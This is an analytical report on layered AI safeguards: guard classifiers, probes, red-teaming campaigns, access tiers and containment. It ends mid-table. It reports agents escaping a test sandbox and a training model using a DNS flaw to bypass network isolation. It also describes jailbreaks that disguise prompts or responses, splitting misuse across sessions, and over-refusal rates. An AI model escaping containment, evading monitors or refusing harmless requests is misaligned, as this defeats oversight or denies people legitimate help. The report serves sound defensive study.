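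Each guard tends to do best on tests close to its own policy. On a test in Singlish, a form of English spoken in Singapore, LionGuard 2 had an F1 score of 88 percent, compared with 64 percent for OpenAI's moderation service. On OpenAI's own test set, LionGuard 2 scored 71 percent and OpenAI's service 77 percent. The Singlish comparison favours LionGuard 2, whose developers helped create the test. It is fairer to give every guard the same policy where possible. *Lost in Localization* (2025), which introduces the Singlish test, did this with gpt-oss-safeguard but had to map the categories of the other guards.

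General policies can also leave out harms in specialist fields. Choi and colleagues wrote a test of 2,275 financial, medical and legal cases. One prompt asks how to hide large "haircuts", which in finance are reductions in the value a lender assigns to an asset. The table gives F1 scores for classifying the prompts.

| Guard | F1 score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.5% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 14.1% |
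| Llama Guard 3 | 71.1% |
| WildGuard | 84.4% |
| ExpGuard, trained without specialist examples | 85.3% |
| ExpGuard | 93.3% |

Specialist training examples raised ExpGuard's score by 8 points. Without them it still scored far higher than the two commercial services, so unfamiliar jargon probably explains only a small part of their poor results. A narrower definition of harm seems a more likely cause, since Azure's four categories are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. If so, a more capable model enforcing the same four categories would still miss most of these cases.

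Some of the test's labels are debatable. For example, it labels a question about how to profit from differences between bookmakers' odds as harmful, while noting that the practice isn't always illegal. Bank professionals checked the financial labels, but only language models labelled the medical and legal cases. A developer who adds ExpGuard therefore adopts its standard for which betting questions are acceptable.

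### Which kind of diversity to add

Implementation diversity is easier to manage because the developer can measure every layer against the same labels and give users one set of rules. If layers disagree, at least one has made an error or the policy is unclear. Implementation diversity is the right choice when the policy covers the harms that matter but the models often fail to recognise them. Its benefit is limited because models from different developers tend to make the same errors.

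Specification diversity is the only kind that can catch a harm the first policy omits. When a developer knows of an omission, adding the category to the existing policy is usually better, and it is cheaper than running a second layer. A second policy is more useful for gaps that nobody has noticed, if its authors have different concerns. The missing category in Egal and Taskin's audit shows that having many authors isn't enough. A policy written by bankers or child-protection workers seems more likely to fill gaps than another general list from an AI company.

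Conflicting policies are also hard to explain to users. Llama Guard's default policy forbids responses containing specialised medical advice. If the developer's own policy allows the nurse's question about treating a poisoned patient, the protected model will answer it, and Llama Guard, correctly applying its default policy, will block the answer. If she complains, the developer has to defend a rule it didn't write and may not agree with.

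The developer can avoid much of this by publishing one policy and assigning parts of it to different layers. A specialist guard might enforce only the financial rules, and the developer could ignore Llama Guard's flags for medical advice. Each refusal would then rest on a rule the developer accepts. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* describes a slower mode that names the violated categories, which could help staff handle complaints. But a model's stated reason may not be what produced its verdict, and showing that reason to users helps attackers.

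### Testing which kind a stack lacks

The test cases have to come from outside the policy. In the example with policy A, a test set written from the policy would include none of the address requests, and testers would measure a miss rate of 0.1 percent instead of 10.1 percent. Complaints, incident reports and interviews with specialists are better sources. *BELLS-O* (2026) adds that some taxonomies devote several categories to cyberattacks but put assault, drug offences and harassment into one, so a test with equal numbers per category would overrepresent cyberattacks.

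For each harmful request that gets past the whole stack, reviewers should check whether any layer's written policy forbids it. If one does, that layer made an error, and a different model might catch the request. If none does, the policies have a gap. If reviewers can't agree on what a policy requires, the developer should rewrite the rule before buying another guard.

The developer can then change the model and the policy separately. Suppose 100 harmful requests got past a guard that accepts policy text. The developer runs them through a different model with the same policy, and then through the original model with a different policy. If the new model catches 8 of the 100 and the new policy catches 45, the stack mainly lacks specification diversity. The developer also needs to test both changes on harmless requests, because a policy that forbids nearly everything would catch all 100. *Towards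 Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* applies a similar idea to images by testing guards on policies they weren't trained on.

This comparison only works if the guard model follows the policy it receives. To check, the developer can add a rule against something harmless, such as questions about gardening, and see whether the model starts to flag it. A model that ignores the new rule is still enforcing the policy it learned in training, so changing the written policy adds no diversity.

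## Input, output and whole-exchange screening in red-teaming and live traffic

Layers that enforce the same policy can differ in how much of a conversation they read. An input screen reads the prompt before the model answers, so it can stop a request before the user sees anything. But it has to predict the answer from the prompt alone. If it passes a prompt that looks innocent, it can't catch a dangerous answer later.

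An output screen checks the model's response. It can let the nurse's question through and still block a response that moves from treating the poisoning to making the toxin. But it lacks context. If a user describes two poisons and asks which is harder to detect, the response "the second one" is harmful only as an answer to that question, and a screen that checks only the response has no basis for flagging it.

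An exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and response together, takes more computing because it must keep reading as the response grows. Like any screen that reads responses during generation, it may also act only after the user has seen the first few sentences.

### Anthropic's move to a single classifier

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, used one classifier for prompts and another for responses. Both learned from synthetic examples based on a constitution. According to Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this system cut the success rate of attacks from 86 to 4.4 percent but used 23.7 percent more compute. Participants in a bounty programme found one universal jailbreak, an attack method that works on most of the test questions in a subject.

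Cunningham and colleagues tested the two-classifier design further and found two broad weaknesses. Some attacks disguised the request so that the prompt looked harmless, and others led to responses that looked harmless to a classifier that hadn't read the prompt. Such attacks can also make the model's answers worse. Two cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74 percent to 32 and 49 percent. An attacker who gets past the classifiers this way may therefore receive wrong instructions, but the gap between the two results suggests that some attacks reduce accuracy much less than others.

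Cunningham and colleagues then replaced the two classifiers with one exchange classifier, and later with two designs that use less compute. For each design, they offered red-teamers a maximum of $25,000 to $35,000 to find a single attack that would get the model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to at least six of the eight with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gives. Language models grade the answers.

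| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Computing cost | Live traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade of exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

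The exchange classifier's lower vulnerability rate could easily be due to chance. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, the exchange classifier would still have two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about 25 percent of the time. Attackers also needed longer to beat the exchange classifier, but that comparison is based on even fewer cases. Four of the 13 attacks on the older system got answers to all eight questions, and red-teamers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. Only one attack on the exchange classifier got all eight answers, and it took 100 hours.

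Red-teamers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries across the three designs that read whole exchanges. If these designs were no better than the separate classifiers, a result this good would occur between 4 and 5 percent of the time. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because one red-teamer can find several related attacks.

The systems also protected different models. The older pair of classifiers protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the exchange classifier protected Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues think this made little difference, because earlier tests had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. A more serious problem is that the exchange classifier was a larger model than the older output classifier, so the comparison can't separate the effect of model size from the effect of seeing the prompt with the response. To separate them, testers would need to give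 the larger model the responses without the prompts.

The exchange classifier replaced two layers with one, and the system became, if anything, harder to attack. Judging the system by its number of layers would have wrongly suggested that it had become weaker. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a developer could run an exchange classifier alongside an output classifier, but they didn't test that combination.

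### The final design and its cost

In the production system, a probe reads the activations of the protected model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, during every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to an external classifier, which Anthropic trained from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then decides on a weighted average of the two logits,

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

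The classifier runs only on exchanges the probe escalates, so the difference between the two detectors can reduce misses and false refusals only in those exchanges. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of traffic, and the system ultimately flagged less than 1 percent of those exchanges.

The design costs less than a fortieth as much to run as the single exchange classifier. Moving to a cascade with newer models and more efficient software cut the cost about fivefold, and the probe cut it another eightfold. The first stage of the earlier cascade took about 77 percent of the computing, so replacing it with a probe that uses almost no computing leaves about 23 percent. Escalating 5.5 percent of traffic instead of 10 percent reduces that to about 13 percent, or roughly an eighth. Anthropic estimates that the whole system would add about 1 percent to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

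Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05 percent flag rate during December 2025 in a shadow deployment, a trial in which a system scores live traffic, normally without acting on the scores. In its summary, Anthropic calls this the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper reports it as a share of all traffic, some of which may have been harmful. Flagged harmless queries therefore made up at most 0.05 percent of traffic.

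Anthropic describes this as an 87 percent drop from the first system's 0.38 percent. But Cunningham and colleagues' version of the older design flagged 0.073 percent, so most of that drop came before they changed what the classifiers read. The final system flagged about 40 percent more traffic than the cascade it replaced. Its lower vulnerability rate could therefore come partly from a stricter operating point, although differences in the traffic could also explain the extra flags.

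### What the probe learned

Probes that flag harm during generation are difficult to train because each label applies to a whole exchange. A harmful response may begin with several harmless sentences, and a simple training method would teach the probe to treat them as suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. First, they averaged the probe's logits over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd token couldn't trigger a flag. Second, they weighted the training error at each token t by

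w(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(s)), summed over all tokens s in the exchange

where z(t) is the averaged logit. Tokens that the probe scores as harmless get almost no weight, so it can give a low score to a harmless opening without penalty. A confident flag in a harmless exchange gets a high weight and a large penalty. Either change reduced the number of attacks that got through, and using both worked best.

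Reading every layer of the model instead of a few also helped. The best probe let through about 1.4 percent of roughly 7,000 red-teaming exchanges and did almost as well as the Haiku 4.5 classifier while using far less computation. On an open model with 27 billion parameters, such a probe would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with some 8 billion for a small external model. However, the best probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did, which could be a problem for users like the nurse.

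The probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's scores than the other external classifier's did. That alone doesn't show that combining the probe with the Haiku classifier is useful, because random noise in the probe's scores would also lower the correlation. The study also used rank correlation, which covers the whole range of scores, while a stack's joint miss rate depends on cases below the threshold. The drop in successful attacks when the two were combined is better evidence, though it involves few cases, since 1.4 percent of 7,000 is about 100.

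The choice of test cases may also have favoured the probe. If the red-teamers produced these exchanges while attacking systems with external classifiers, they had tuned their attacks against that kind of classifier and not against a probe. The later red-teaming of the full production system was a fairer test, because participants could adapt to both the classifiers and the probe.

### Why other probes added less

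Karne's probes shared the text guards' blind spot for indirect wording, and Alotaibi and Ahmed's middle probe blocked none of the prompts adapted to it. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested 38 activation monitors on 15 open models and reached a similarly negative conclusion in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. The table compares the three studies that tested probes alongside text classifiers.

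| | Cunningham and colleagues | Karne | Mishra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Synthetic exchanges about weapons | 3,000 general prompts | 200 to 4,000 general prompts |
| Text covered | Prompt and response | Prompt | Prompt |
| Test cases | Red-teamers' attacks on one subject | Harmful requests in softer wording | Requests reworded in several ways |
| Main result | Combining a probe with a classifier stopped more attacks | Probes missed more answered requests than most guards | Probes matched text classifiers trained on the same prompts |

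Mishra and colleagues' most useful finding concerns where a monitor reads the activations. They compared the last token of the user's request with the last token before the model's reply, which belongs to the fixed text that separates the two. To find out whether a monitor's score reflects the request or the model's own decision to refuse, they took pairs of models, A and B, and the prompts that one refused and the other answered. They then computed

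Π = π(A) + π(B) − 1

where π(A) is the probability that A's score is higher for a prompt A refused than for one A answered, and π(B) is the same for B. If the score depends only on the prompt, it ranks the prompts identically for both models. Whatever it gets right for A it gets wrong for B, and Π is 0.

For Latent Guard, which Karne also tested, Π was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. For the model's own probability of opening with a refusal, Π was 0.45. Latent Guard is therefore nearly independent of the model's refusal when applied at the end of the request, but largely repeats it when applied just before the reply.

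The monitors had little advantage over other layers, whether placed at the end of the request or just before the reply. Mishra and colleagues set each monitor to flag as many harmless prompts as the protected model refused. At the end of the request, a linear probe caught 31.5 percent of the reworded harmful prompts, compared with 32.7 percent for an ordinary text classifier trained on the same examples and 32.1 percent for the model's refusals. Just before the reply, Latent Guard caught 43.9 percent, but much of this gain came from replies that a simple search for refusal phrases had counted as answers. Only 13 of the 135 such replies to harmful prompts that the researchers audited gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals that the search had missed.

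Training labels also affect this overlap. Latent Guard's original training set pairs harmful prompts that the model refused with harmless ones that it answered, so a monitor can fit those labels by detecting refusal. Cunningham and colleagues labelled exchanges by whether they contained harm, using scores from a large external classifier. A probe trained on these labels still added information, even though it could have copied the classifier's errors. Labels from the process that generated the synthetic data worked about as well.

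Probes trained on prompts alone sometimes beat text classifiers. In Mishra and colleagues' tests, a linear probe trained on 4,000 examples did clearly better in all 15 models on harmful requests that came with a persuasive justification. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, a 2026 paper, reports AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93 for probes on four models, against 0.73 for the best text classifier, on a test of alarming but harmless questions and their harmful counterparts. On a second benchmark, by other authors, the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the text classifier 0.64. At their default threshold, the probes also flagged 29 to 42 percent of that benchmark's alarming but harmless prompts.

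The most likely reason for the conflict is that Cunningham and colleagues' probe also covers the response. If soft wording lowers both the model's and the monitor's estimate of harm, the prompt may contain too little evidence for either, but a detailed harmful answer gives the monitor more evidence. The narrow subject probably helped too, since a probe for weapons doesn't need to recognise every kind of harm. No study has varied these factors one at a time. A direct test would use the 340 indirect requests that Gemma answered in Karne's study. Researchers could train one probe on prompts and another on whole exchanges, with the same examples and labels, and count how many of the guards' misses each one catches.

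### Judging the answer to reduce over-refusal

In *Safe Responses Matter*, Li and Zhan (2026) tested whether a monitor that judges responses refuses fewer harmless requests. Their monitor, OutGuard, protects multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. It trains a small classifier for each layer of the model, keeps those that do well on validation data, and blocks a response if most of them flag it. The classifiers learn to flag only harmful answers, so the training label is "safe" when the model refuses a harmful request or replies with a warning.

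Li and Zhan compared OutGuard with LoD, an earlier monitor that also reads activations, and with a version of LoD retrained on OutGuard's labels. The first four result columns come from their main test set, and the last two from the harmless questions in XSTest, with matching images added.

| Monitor | Misses, LLaVA | Safe responses blocked, LLaVA | Misses, Qwen | Safe responses blocked, Qwen | XSTest refused, LLaVA | XSTest refused, Qwen |
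|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoD | 0.3% | 62.5% | 0% | 63.9% | 88% | 100% |
| LoD, retrained | 9.5% | 11.2% | 0.3% | 13.0% | 71% | 100% |
| OutGuard | 5.5% | 7.5% | 1.2% | 6.3% | 58% | 63% |

Most of the improvement on the main test came from the labels. Retraining LoD on them cut the share of safe responses it blocked from about 63 percent to between 11 and 13 percent, and OutGuard's different design lowered that share by only another 4 to 7 points. On LLaVA, the retrained LoD missed many more harmful responses than the original.

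The original LoD may have been better for users than its 63 percent figure suggests. In the full collection, 847 of the 1,347 safe responses (63 percent) were refusals or warnings in reply to harmful requests. If the test set has the same mix, a monitor that blocked every harmful request and no harmless one would score 63 percent, almost the same as LoD. Blocking a request that the model would have refused anyway makes very little difference to an honest user.

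XSTest is a better measure of over-refusal because every request is harmless. OutGuard refused fewer of these questions than any other monitor tested, but it still refused more than half. On unfamiliar data it blocked 21 to 26 percent of safe responses. Judging the answer therefore reduces over-refusal, but OutGuard would still frustrate many users who ask harmless questions in alarming words.

Five language models labelled the training and test data by majority vote, so the results can't show whether OutGuard misses harms that those models tend to overlook. OutGuard took about 0.2 seconds per decision. Li and Zhan say the check finishes before the answer does, but their equations use activations from the response's tokens, so a user might have to wait for the full answer before seeing any of it.

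In a stack, OutGuard has the advantage of concentrating on harmful requests that the protected model answers, but it depends heavily on that model's behaviour. If an update makes the model refuse less often, OutGuard will have to screen kinds of harmful answers that were rare in its training data, so the developer would need to retrain it. By design, it also gives no signal when someone repeatedly sends harmful requests that the model refuses. A separate input screen could record those requests for account review.

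Reading responses can also introduce new blind spots. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examined training data for guards. In one widely used dataset, no response to a harmful prompt combined refusal wording with a "harmful" label, and in a second dataset only 0.26 percent of such responses did. A guard trained on such data can learn to treat a response with cautious wording as safe, whatever follows that wording. All seven guard models tested made this kind of error. Two guards from different companies that read responses could easily share this weakness if they were trained on similar data.

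### What a developer's own red-teaming can establish

The production system's red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak. This is good evidence that similar red-teamers can't quickly break the system, but weaker evidence that universal jailbreaks are extremely rare. If participants find them at a constant average rate, finding none in 1,736 hours is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a rate as high as one every 580 hours or so. At that rate, fifteen people working full time would find about one a week.

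More skilled attackers may do much better. In an earlier abstract, Cunningham and colleagues called the two-stage cascade production-grade after more than 560,000 red-team queries. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for that cascade, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and FAR.AI, a research organisation, for red-teaming versions of their systems, but report no separate results from these groups.

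Changes between campaigns make the vulnerability rates harder to compare. For the last two designs, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the replaced questions with their grading checklists, which should have made attacks easier to develop. The query count also depends on the classifiers, because it includes only users who had more than 5 percent of their queries refused. A stricter classifier puts more users over that threshold, which adds queries to the total and lowers the apparent vulnerability rate. The count leaves out careful attackers who rarely trigger a refusal.

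A developer chooses the questions, the rewards and the definition of success. In this case, all the questions concerned weapons that the constitution already covers, so participants had no reason to look for harms it leaves out. Outside testers can address part of this problem if they choose their own targets and are allowed to publish what they find. A developer comparing two designs would learn more by having the same red-teamers attack both in random order, with the same protected model and rate of false refusals.

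Red-teaming an assembled system can also expose failures that comparing classifiers would not. Cunningham and colleagues report that software bugs sometimes worked as jailbreaks, because even a perfect classifier can't help if the surrounding system fails to run it or ignores its output. If a probe and an external classifier depend on the same faulty code, one bug can disable both, however different their errors are. Developers therefore need to test the connections between layers, including what happens when a layer returns no answer.

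## Access controls and what developers disclose about their stacks

Content classifiers all assess text, so wording that hides a harmful aim can get past several of them at once. Access controls are based on who is asking and the account's history. Rewording a request changes neither, so access controls may stop people whose requests get past every classifier, though these controls have their own weaknesses.

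| Control | What it judges | What gets past it | Harmless users it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Whether people are who they claim to be | Stolen or false identities, and real people with bad intentions | People without the accepted documents |
| Tiered access | Whether someone has a good reason to get risky help | Dishonest insiders and stolen approved accounts | Independent researchers and small organisations |
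| Rate limit | How much an account asks for in a given time | Patient users and people with several accounts | Heavy users |
| Account ban | What the account has already done | New accounts | People whom the developer wrongly flagged |
| Review across sessions | Patterns in an account's history | Work spread over several accounts | Professionals whose ordinary work fits the pattern |

These weaknesses have little to do with how requests are worded, but access controls and classifiers can still fail together. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, failures coincide because some requests are harder than others, and differences in attackers' skill can have the same effect. A state-backed group, for example, can probably both obtain false papers and word its requests carefully. If skilled attackers are as common as hard requests were in the earlier example, and as likely to get past each layer, an identity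 check and a classifier will both miss about 6.4 percent of attackers, even though one checks documents and the other reads text.

A classifier evaluates each message separately, but someone who passes an identity check with a stolen passport keeps access until the developer bans the account. Testers therefore need to count the misses shared by both layers per attacker as well as per request.

### Work spread over many sessions

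A group in Yemen used Anthropic's Claude to develop guidance software for a rocket, according to The National's account of Anthropic's findings. The Abu Dhabi newspaper identifies the group as the Houthis. Anthropic's safeguards blocked some requests, but the group hid its aims and divided the work between sessions. It eventually test-fired a guided rocket, though Anthropic found no evidence that the group had fielded an operational weapon.

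A classifier that reads one exchange at a time may have little to go on in such a case, because each question can look like ordinary engineering. Review across sessions can combine weak evidence. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to someone building a weapon, and that person sends messages that a weapon builder is 1.5 times as likely to send as anyone else. One message hardly changes the odds. If the messages were independent evidence, 30 of them would multiply the odds by 1.5³⁰, or about 190,000, and the probability that the account belongs to a weapon builder would rise to about 66 percent. If the same person spread the 30 messages evenly over three accounts, the probability for each account would be only about 0.06 percent.

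The independence assumption overstates the evidence. An aerospace student also asks long series of related questions, so later messages add much less evidence than the first few. But the example still shows why review and identity checks belong together, since review needs a long history and identity checks make it harder to split that history between accounts.

David Reis, who works for the AI security company Alice, told The National that people are easier to catch once investigators can connect several actions that would raise no alarm separately. His employer sells tools for detecting this kind of abuse, but his argument is sound. The case is evidence that content safeguards were insufficient, but the newspaper doesn't report how many accounts the group used or how long it went unnoticed, so the case doesn't show that account review would have stopped the group sooner. The policy may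 also have had a gap, because the classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues tested cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and requests about rocket guidance may have faced weaker screening.

A ban has limited value once the work has left the service. The group had built simulation tools that it could run offline, where Anthropic could not see or stop their use. The Frontier Model Forum recommends complementing technical safeguards with measures in wider society, which could still help after the work has moved offline. A banned user can also go to another company. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by FAR.AI, found that safeguards vary greatly across companies and kinds of risk.

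### Tiered access to cyber tools

Access tiers suit cybersecurity because defenders and attackers ask for much the same help. OpenAI runs a programme called Daybreak for security professionals. In August 2026 it added two tiers, Blue and Red, and a model for approved users only, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Blue is for defenders, while Red customers use advanced or unreleased models to test systems by attacking them.

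In November, OpenAI offered a newer model, GPT-6 Cyber, first to a limited number of Red customers. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to find exploitable vulnerabilities while staying within the scope that researchers set. OpenAI claims that it outperforms GPT-6 Astra at most cyber work, even on requests that Astra accepts, which implies that Astra refuses others. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), the new safeguards include stricter identity and account security requirements, more frequent check-ins by the model with OpenAI during high-risk work, and extra monitoring for rule-breaking.

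Loosening content safeguards for approved users makes the stack depend more heavily on the approval process. Suppose a stack with a single setting misses 10 percent of harmful requests. Moving professionals to a looser trusted tier lets the developer tighten the ordinary tier, which then misses only 5 percent, while the trusted tier misses 60 percent. If 2 percent of harmful requests come from trusted accounts, the overall miss rate is 0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × 60, or 6.1 percent. Once trusted accounts send more than about 9 percent of harmful requests, the two tiers together miss more than the single setting did. Attackers have a reason to raise that share, since a stolen trusted account is more useful to them than an ordinary one. A miss in the trusted tier may also do more damage, because the model there is more capable.

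The check-ins and monitoring for GPT-6 Cyber continue after approval, so they can catch a dishonest customer or a stolen account that the identity check let through.

Tiers also exclude people with good reasons to want access. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers complain that the Blue tier's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. Such exclusion is a different kind of false refusal. If a classifier wrongly blocks the nurse's question about a poisoned patient, she can rephrase it, but rephrasing won't help if she fails an identity check. OpenAI says that thousands of professionals take part in Daybreak, and its *Daybreak* page offers defenders $1 billion in credits, but credits don't help applicants OpenAI turns down.

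### OpenAI's four layers

In November 2026, OpenAI gave a broader account of its safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which names four layers: model alignment (training the model to behave as intended), sandboxing (running it in a closed environment), safeguards that block actions or answers, and monitoring. How much OpenAI relies on each layer depends on the stage.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containing the model. Before July, it relied too heavily on containment, and its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's post, the company concluded that sandboxing alone can't restrain highly capable models. It rebuilt its research systems with several barriers, including restricted permissions, virtual machines and network boundaries, and cut training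 environments off from the live internet.

When employees start to use a model, they can give it access to the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal systems. Containment then offers less protection, so OpenAI relies more on alignment, system-level safeguards and real-time monitoring. At public release, OpenAI also has to protect against misuse by customers. A list of four layers therefore doesn't mean that all four are equally strong at every stage.

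Barriers of the same kind can also share a weakness. On September 20, a model in training used a configuration mistake in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to get past network isolation and gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. A second network barrier with the same configuration would have had the same flaw.

OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an instruction. It runs in the infrastructure that generates the output, so it doesn't depend on each research project having a working off switch, and a bug in one project can't disable it. But the 35 seconds start only when someone gives the instruction, so the Control Room can't make up for monitoring that fails to detect a problem.

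### What developers publish

GovAI's survey of safeguards against extreme misuse lists pre-release evaluations as a current practice. The evaluations help developers decide on release conditions and other safeguards, but they don't block misuse themselves, so a developer shouldn't count them as another layer. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes access restrictions and monitoring among its defences against misuse.

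It is much harder to learn how well these layers work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers differ widely in how much they share about safeguards and monitoring, and that evidence of effectiveness across real-world uses is limited. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria for how they identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. This helps hold companies to their commitments, but even a good framework can describe two layers that miss the same requests.

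Developers have published some of the numbers needed to calculate overlap:

- OpenAI's system card for Astra gives SecureBio's miss rate for the whole safeguarded system on biology, without showing which layers missed which requests.
- Cunningham and colleagues reported how pairs of Anthropic's detectors performed on red-teaming exchanges.
- Anthropic's study of Claude Code comes closest to a published joint miss rate, since its counts imply that 10.4 percent of the planted commands got past both the classifier and the human testers.

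Even the Claude Code counts cover only two layers, and none of the three sources reports each layer's misses on the same set of cases for a deployed chatbot. Without that data, outsiders can't tell which layers are redundant. Publishing total misses for each layer and each pair of layers would reveal much less to attackers than publishing the requests that got through, although a developer might still want to withhold the worst figures until it has fixed the problem.

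Access controls are harder to include in such a table because an identity check doesn't produce a verdict on each prompt. In *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues propose measuring effort instead. In their example, a developer has red-teamers estimate how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, then uses the estimate in a model of how much the assistant adds to the risk of misuse. Access controls and classifiers can both raise this estimate, since a banned attacker needs a new account and a better classifier takes more attempts to evade. The total wouldn't show how much each layer contributes, so the developer would have to repeat the test with one layer switched off.

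Outside evaluators may eventually publish more. OpenAI has signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the assessment, these evaluators can get access to source code, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo will examine whether a model could work covertly against its developers and whether existing safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. These projects concern the model's own behaviour, so they may reveal little about cases where several safeguards miss the same request from a malicious customer. But evaluators with this much access could measure those cases too.

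### Seven alignment techniques and seven ways to fail

Where nobody has measured whether layers fail together, researchers can still ask which ones would fail under the same conditions. Dung and Mai did this for seven ways of making AI systems safe in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2026, first released October 2025). They left out monitoring and governance controls, but called them promising additions because they work so differently from those seven.

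One of the techniques trains a model on feedback from people, and another uses feedback from a second AI. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. In debate, two AIs argue before a human judge. Iterated amplification has a person split hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs to solve, then trains a stronger AI on the results. Representation engineering finds and alters a model's internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict but wouldn't pursue goals.

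| Condition | Techniques marked as failing | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the technique's cost | Amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to feign good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | None |
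| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Narrow training on bad examples causes bad behaviour in general | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Judging an answer isn't much easier than producing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI | None |

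Of the 49 combinations, Dung and Mai mark 27 as failures, 19 as safe and 3 as unclear. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many failure modes. The three techniques that are cheapest to add to current training (human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong) share five of the seven conditions. Debate and representation engineering share only one, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them. They also suggest keeping some techniques in reserve, in case circumstances change and the ones in use stop working.

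The table can't give a failure rate, because a mark means only that a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under a condition. Calculating a joint failure rate also requires the probability of the condition and the probability that both techniques fail when it occurs. Suppose two techniques share one condition and fail independently when it occurs. If the condition has a 50 percent chance of occurring and each technique then fails 90 percent of the time, both fail with probability 0.5 × 0.9², or about 40 percent. The table would have the same marks if those figures were 5 and 20 percent, but the probability that both fail would be 0.2 percent.

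Techniques without a shared mark can also fail together, because the conditions under which they fail may be related. Debate is vulnerable to collusion, and representation engineering is vulnerable to models that fake good behaviour. A model that can collude may well be able to fake good behaviour too, which would make the two techniques less diverse than they look.

Some of the table's marks are also doubtful. It lists iterated amplification as safe from both deception and collusion, but Dung and Mai warn in their discussion that AIs working on different subtasks may be prone to both. They call the analysis exploratory and expect later evidence to change it. The table is most useful for choosing which pairs to test first, and a developer could use a similar table the same way for identity checks, account review and classifiers.

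## Over-blocking, delay and upkeep

Every layer a developer adds blocks some requests from people who never misuse the system and can slow down their other requests. It also needs maintenance for as long as it runs.

### How false refusals add up

Suppose n layers each wrongly flag a share f of harmless requests, and the stack blocks whatever any of them flags. If their false flags are independent, the share of harmless traffic that the stack refuses is

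1 − (1 − f)^n

Seven independent layers that each flag 1 percent of harmless requests will together refuse about 6.8 percent. If all seven flag the same harmless requests, the total stays at 1 percent. To keep the total at 1 percent with independent layers, each could flag only 0.14 percent. In the earlier bell-curve example, that stricter threshold lowers a layer's catch rate from 90 to 73 percent. Layers that change the prompt or the model's behaviour can cause more refusals than the formula predicts, as in the stack that refused 83 percent of a benchmark's harmless prompts.

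When layers wrongly flag the same kinds of requests, they refuse fewer harmless requests in total, but the refusals fall on the same people. Suppose 2 percent of harmless requests are borderline questions like the nurse's. Each layer flags 40 percent of these and 0.2 percent of the rest, so its overall rate is again 1 percent. Seven such layers refuse only 3.3 percent of harmless traffic, but they refuse 97 percent of the borderline questions.

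The joint-miss formula also shows what a second layer adds. Suppose two equally good layers each miss a share p of harmful requests and wrongly flag a share f of harmless ones. Let ψ be the correlation between their false flags, as φ is between their misses. Then

extra share of harmful requests caught = p(1 − p)(1 − φ)

extra share of harmless requests refused = f(1 − f)(1 − ψ)

The table applies this to a million requests, ten of them harmful, with p at 10 percent and f at 1 percent.

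| φ (misses) | ψ (false flags) | Extra harmful requests caught | Extra harmless requests refused | Refusals per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
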